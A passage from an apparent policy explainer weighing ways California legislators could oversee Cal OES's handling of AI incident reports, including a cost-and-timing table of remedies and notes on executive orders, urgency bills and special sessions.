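Oversight can become partisan, as the near party-line vote on the fusion center audit showed. Mandatory audits would help because legislators wouldn't have to vote for each one, and briefing leaders of both parties would prevent either party from controlling the information. Democratic and Republican staff jointly conducted the 2012 Senate investigation, which criticized a department in a Democratic administration. In California, where one party controls the Legislature and the governor's office, too little scrutiny may be a bigger risk than too much.

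The expense is a strong objection to creating an inspector general for the AI files alone. Publishing the numbers should add little expense, because Cal OES must know them anyway if it is managing the program properly.

| Remedy | Rough yearly cost | Earliest result | Failures it could catch | Does it need a bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published numbers | A few days of staff time | Early 2027 | Unread reports, some exaggeration | No, but a bill would make them permanent |
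| Regular audit | $150,000 | 2028 | Unread reports, weak security, uneven treatment of companies, some misuse, false totals | Yes, though the audit committee can approve a single audit now |
| Inspector general for all of Cal OES | $2.4 million | Probably 2029 | Unread reports, favoritism, misuse, the source of a leak | Yes |
| Confidential briefings | A few days of staff time | Early 2027, if Cal OES agrees | Ignored warnings, exaggeration | Yes, to make them a duty |
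| Access to internal-use summaries | $300,000, with one technical employee | 2027 with an urgency bill, otherwise 2028 | Unread summaries, exaggeration | Yes, unless a subpoena succeeds |
| Expert panel | $60,000 | Mid-2027 | Poor analysis, exaggeration | Probably, if members are to read the reports |

### What could begin in December?

Wolffe reports that Newsom plans to issue an executive order in the week of 7 December so agencies can prepare for the new AI laws. Cal OES is part of Newsom's office, so he could use the same order to make it keep an access log, record its reasons for not sharing a report and publish the numbers. Becerra could cancel the order in January, but he would have to explain why. Legislators could also act without passing legislation, by requesting a single audit and asking Cal OES for private briefings on incident reports.

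The other remedies would take longer, even if legislators moved quickly, because under the California Constitution an ordinary law takes effect on the first 1 January at least 90 days after its enactment. A bill that Newsom signed on 20 December 2026 would take effect on 1 January 2028, the same day as one that Becerra signed the following September.

An urgency bill takes effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house and can't create a new office. Legislators could probably use one to require briefings or open the summaries to certain members, but not to establish an inspector general.

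Newsom would prefer a special session, which he said would let the laws take effect immediately. An ordinary bill from a special session actually takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, still much sooner than January 2028. Wolffe thinks Becerra is more likely to call one. In a special session, the Legislature may pass laws only on subjects the governor lists when calling it. If Becerra listed only the regulation of AI companies, a bill to audit Cal OES might have to wait for the regular session.
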